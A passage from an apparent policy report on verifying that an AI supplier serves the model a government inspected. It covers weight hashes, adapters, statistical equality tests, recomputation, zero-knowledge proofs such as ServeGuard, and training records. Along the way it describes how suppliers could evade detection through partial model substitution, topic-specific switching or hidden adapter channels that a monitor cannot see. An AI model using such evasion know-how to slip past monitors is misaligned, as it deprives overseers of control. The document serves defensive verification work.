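These centres offer visits, whereas HCSEC had permanent staff and a work programme that the buyer's government approved. Kaspersky also lost its American business despite its openness. In 2024 the US Commerce Department banned sales of its software, largely because the Russian government had legal power over the company. Antivirus software also needs very frequent updates, so a reviewer who had approved one version would have known little about the version in use a few days later.

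### Weights have no source code

The closest equivalent to a model's source code is the training data, the training program and all the random choices made during training. The closest equivalent to compiling is training, which is very expensive and gives a different result each time. An inspector therefore cannot rebuild a leading model and compare the files.

The inspectors examine the same weights that the supplier runs, which makes the task easier in one respect because they have no build step to verify. But if the supplier compresses the weights or splits them across chips before serving them, the inspectors need to examine that final form or check the conversion.

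In every other respect, the task is harder than it is for ordinary software, because an inspector can learn so little from reading the model file. Banerjee and Aarne point out that security tools can flag a change to ordinary code, whereas poisoned training data becomes part of what the model has learned. When a program update changes 200 lines, a reviewer can read them, but retraining a model may shift nearly every weight slightly, and no inspector can tell from the list of changes which ones matter.

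### A hash of everything

Comparing hashes is the easiest way to show that two files of weights are the same. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up a terabyte, and a machine that hashes two gigabytes a second would finish in just over eight minutes. The result is practically certain, but it does not show that the provider used this file to answer the ministry's question. The ministry needs an attested enclave or one of the other methods below to show that.

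The file of main weights is also only part of the product. Anthropic's three methods for the hidden safeguards in Fable 5 could all have worked without touching it, so its hash could have matched on every request. A useful hash has to cover at least the following:

- the main weights, in the form the supplier serves
- any adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust the model
- the system prompt and any rules for changing the user's text
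- classifiers, filters and the rules that send some requests to another model
- the serving software and its settings, including any steering of the model's activations

Adapters are especially easy to overlook because they are small. Suppose one layer of a model contains a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers. A common type of adapter stores its changes to that layer as two thin grids, for instance 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. A supplier can keep thousands of these adapters and load a different one for each customer.

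The supplier could hash each component, put the hashes in a list, and hash the list. The ministry would then need to compare only one short string. If that string changed, the ministry could use the list to find which component was different. Some components may vary by customer or by request, so the list also has to include the rules for choosing among them.

### Testing whether an API serves the stated model

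A ministry with only black-box access can compare answers from the model in use with answers from the inspected version, which inspectors would have to record during their visit. Language models choose words partly at random, so two copies of the same model will often answer a question differently. The test therefore compares whole collections of answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared answers from an online service with answers from a reference model by scoring how similar pairs of answers were. If the answers within each set are more alike than answers from different sets, the models probably differ. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of alterations. The researchers then tried it on commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models. Of 31 services, 11 gave answers that differed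 statistically from those of the weights Meta had published. Customers of those 11 were not getting quite the model they might have expected, though the suppliers may have had innocent reasons, such as compressing the model to save money.

These tests are inexpensive and need no cooperation from the supplier after the visit, but they work much less well against a supplier trying to evade them. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that tests based only on text struggled to detect subtle changes to a model, or suppliers that swapped in a different model for a random share of requests. Tests that used the model's word probabilities did better, but many suppliers do not reveal those.

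Partial substitution is much harder to detect than full substitution. If the supplier uses a different model for a share *q* of requests, the average difference between the two collections of answers shrinks to *q* times its full size. Random variation stays about the same, so the tester needs roughly 1/*q*² times as many answers as for full substitution. That is about 100 times as many if a tenth of requests are switched, and about 11 million times as many at 0.03%, the share of traffic that Anthropic expected its hidden safeguards to affect. If the supplier switches models only for documents about one border dispute, a tester who never mentions that dispute will not detect the switch with any number of prompts.

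### Recomputing a sample of answers

A stronger check is to rerun the ministry's own questions on a trusted copy of the inspected model. The supplier records the prompt, the answer and the random numbers used to choose each token. The ministry later picks some of these records, and a machine holding the trusted copy repeats the calculation. The machine can process the finished answer in one pass, which is much faster than writing it token by token.

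The two runs may still differ slightly because a chip's rounding depends on the order in which it adds numbers. The checker has to distinguish this harmless rounding from a real change. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) gave the trusted copy the same random numbers as the service and measured how far each of the service's tokens was from the one the copy would have chosen. With 300 tokens of output, they could distinguish an honest service from one that had compressed its weights to four bits each, almost without error. The method requires no extra work from the supplier beyond keeping the records.

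In *TOPLOC*, Ong and colleagues (2025) had the service save a fingerprint of the model's activations as it generated text, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In their experiments, the fingerprint detected changes to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision with no false positives or false negatives. Detecting altered prompts is particularly useful to a ministry, because the fingerprint of an answer written under a secret instruction will not match one recomputed without it.

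How well this protects the ministry depends on how many answers it checks. If it checks a random 1% and the supplier has used a different model for 100 answers, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 300 such answers the chance is 95%, and with five it is 5%. The ministry can improve its chances by checking most of its sensitive answers and few of the rest. Even if it checks only a fifth of the sensitive ones, it has a 67% chance of catching at least one of five substitutions among them.

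With a closed model, neither side will want the other to control the trusted copy, so they could keep it in an enclave or on a machine that both sides have sealed. Recomputation cannot reveal a backdoor that the inspectors missed, because the trusted copy contains it too.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could make the trusted copy unnecessary. The supplier publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash that reveals nothing about them. With each answer, the supplier sends a proof that the committed weights produced that answer from that prompt. Anyone can check the proof quickly, and a supplier using other weights would have practically no chance of producing one that passed.

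Generating these proofs still takes far too long for everyday use of large models. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model, though the proof was under 200 kilobytes. *zkGPT* (2025) reduced the time for GPT-2, a model about a hundredth of that size, to under 25 seconds. If zkLLM's time grew in proportion to model size, a proof for a trillion-parameter model would take about 19 hours. A ministry might accept that wait for one disputed answer, but not for every summary.

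| Method | Access needed | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the whole product | A trusted machine that reads the files in use | Minutes of computing per version | Anything left out of the hash, or a different file answering the request |
| Statistical test | Ordinary queries, plus reference answers from the inspected model | Many repeated queries | Changes that affect few requests or one subject |
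| Recomputation | The supplier's records and a trusted copy of the model | Rerunning the sampled answers | Rare substitutions outside the sample |
| Cryptographic proof | A commitment to the inspected weights and a proof with each answer | Minutes to hours of computing per answer | Steps that the proof does not cover, such as a filter |

Proofs need much less computation when they cover something smaller than a whole answer. *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, September 2026) showed this for adapters. In its setting, a company publishes an adapter for an open-weight model but wants to keep part of the adapter secret. The buyer runs a monitor that checks some of the model's internal numbers for signs of trouble, and worries that the adapter might respond to signals the monitor cannot detect.

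Looking for such signals in the adapter does not work, because honest adapters also use the unmonitored part of the model. In GPT-2, the type of monitor Dahlem and Vieira studied could not detect anything in 640 of 768 dimensions. Their method instead has the publisher build the adapter so that it can read only what the monitor reads. If *M* is the monitor, a signal *x* is invisible to it when *Mx* = 0. The publisher sets *A*, the part of the adapter that reads the signal, equal to *CM*, where *C* is another grid of numbers. Then *Ax* = *CMx* = 0, so the adapter cannot respond to *x*, whatever *C* contains.

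The publisher proves that *A* has this form without revealing *A* or *C*. Making a proof took between 6.4 and 48 seconds, and checking one took at most about a third of a second. The guarantee is exact, but it rules out only one type of hidden channel. It does not rule out bad behaviour that the monitor could see but fails to recognise, and it does not establish what an online service actually loads.

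This method does not work for a wholly closed model. The buyer works out *M* from the public model, which Dahlem and Vieira treat as trusted. A ministry using a closed model has no trusted public model to start from, because the main weights are both secret and under suspicion.

### Proving how the weights were made

Inspectors who have read the training data also want proof that the supplier trained the model on those data and nothing else.

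Repeating the training would not settle this, partly because computers round their sums, so the order of addition can change the result. A computer that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100 and gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Training involves a vast number of sums, spread over many chips that may not finish in the same order twice, and each small difference affects every later step. Two runs on the same data therefore end with different weights even if the supplier is honest, so an inspector could not tell from a mismatch whether the supplier had cheated.

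The alternative is to record the training as it happens. Aguirre and Millet's proof of concept used a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers. The chip recorded which software the machine was running and signed a statement linking hashes of the training program, the settings and the data to the hash of the finished weights. An inspector with a copy of the data could check that its hash matched the one in the statement.

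When Aguirre and Millet published the system in 2024, it covered only fine-tuning, worked only with public data on Microsoft's cloud, and had not had an outside audit. A record of fine-tuning would not reveal a backdoor that the supplier planted before fine-tuning. They also had not addressed poisoned data, so the record would show which dataset the supplier used but not whether it was safe.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to check a model's training without special hardware in *Proof-of-Learning*. The developer saves copies of the model throughout training, and a checker repeats a few of the steps between one copy and the next. Honest runs differ only slightly over so few steps, so the checker can allow for rounding and reject larger differences. Later researchers found ways to pass this check dishonestly. An inspection team would probably do best to use it alongside logs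 and interviews, since the supplier would then have to keep its account consistent across all three.

### Inspecting every update

The NCSC required the centre to evaluate each relevant Huawei product at least once every two years. A leading AI model may come and go in less time than that. A ministry would need a quicker routine, with the amount of work depending on what had changed:

- **A new system prompt or filtering rule.** Inspectors can read the changed text and rerun the tests on the subjects it affects, perhaps within a day.
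- **New serving software.** They can review the changed source code, rebuild the program and compare hashes, as the centre tried to do with Huawei's.
- **A new adapter.** They cannot read it, but they can run the model with and without it and investigate the differences.
- **New main weights.** They have to repeat almost everything, because clean results for the old weights prove very little about the new ones.

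Until the inspectors finish, the ministry would have to stay on the old version. Suppose the supplier releases new weights every 12 weeks and each inspection takes six weeks. The ministry would then start using each version when it is six weeks old and replace it when it is 18 weeks old. Most officials would hardly notice the delay, but cyber defenders facing attackers with the newest models might. The supplier would also have to keep running the old version, and would presumably charge for that.

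Urgent repairs are harder to delay for inspection. In 2019 the Huawei centre found critical flaws in broadband equipment, and Huawei fixed them on schedule. But the repair included a new command that switched off some of the product's other defences. If the operators had trusted the fix because it was urgent, they would have replaced one serious problem with another. A ministry could install an urgent fix to an AI system before inspecting it, but it would be wise to restrict the model's tools and keep it away from the most sensitive documents until the inspection is finished.

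Governments could share this work if they all used the same version, with the same hash. Each could inspect a different part, or repeat another's tests if it doubted the results. A supplier that prepares a separate version for each government makes this impossible, as Britain found with its five versions of one base station. A ministry should therefore be wary of too much customisation, even when the supplier offers it as a favour.
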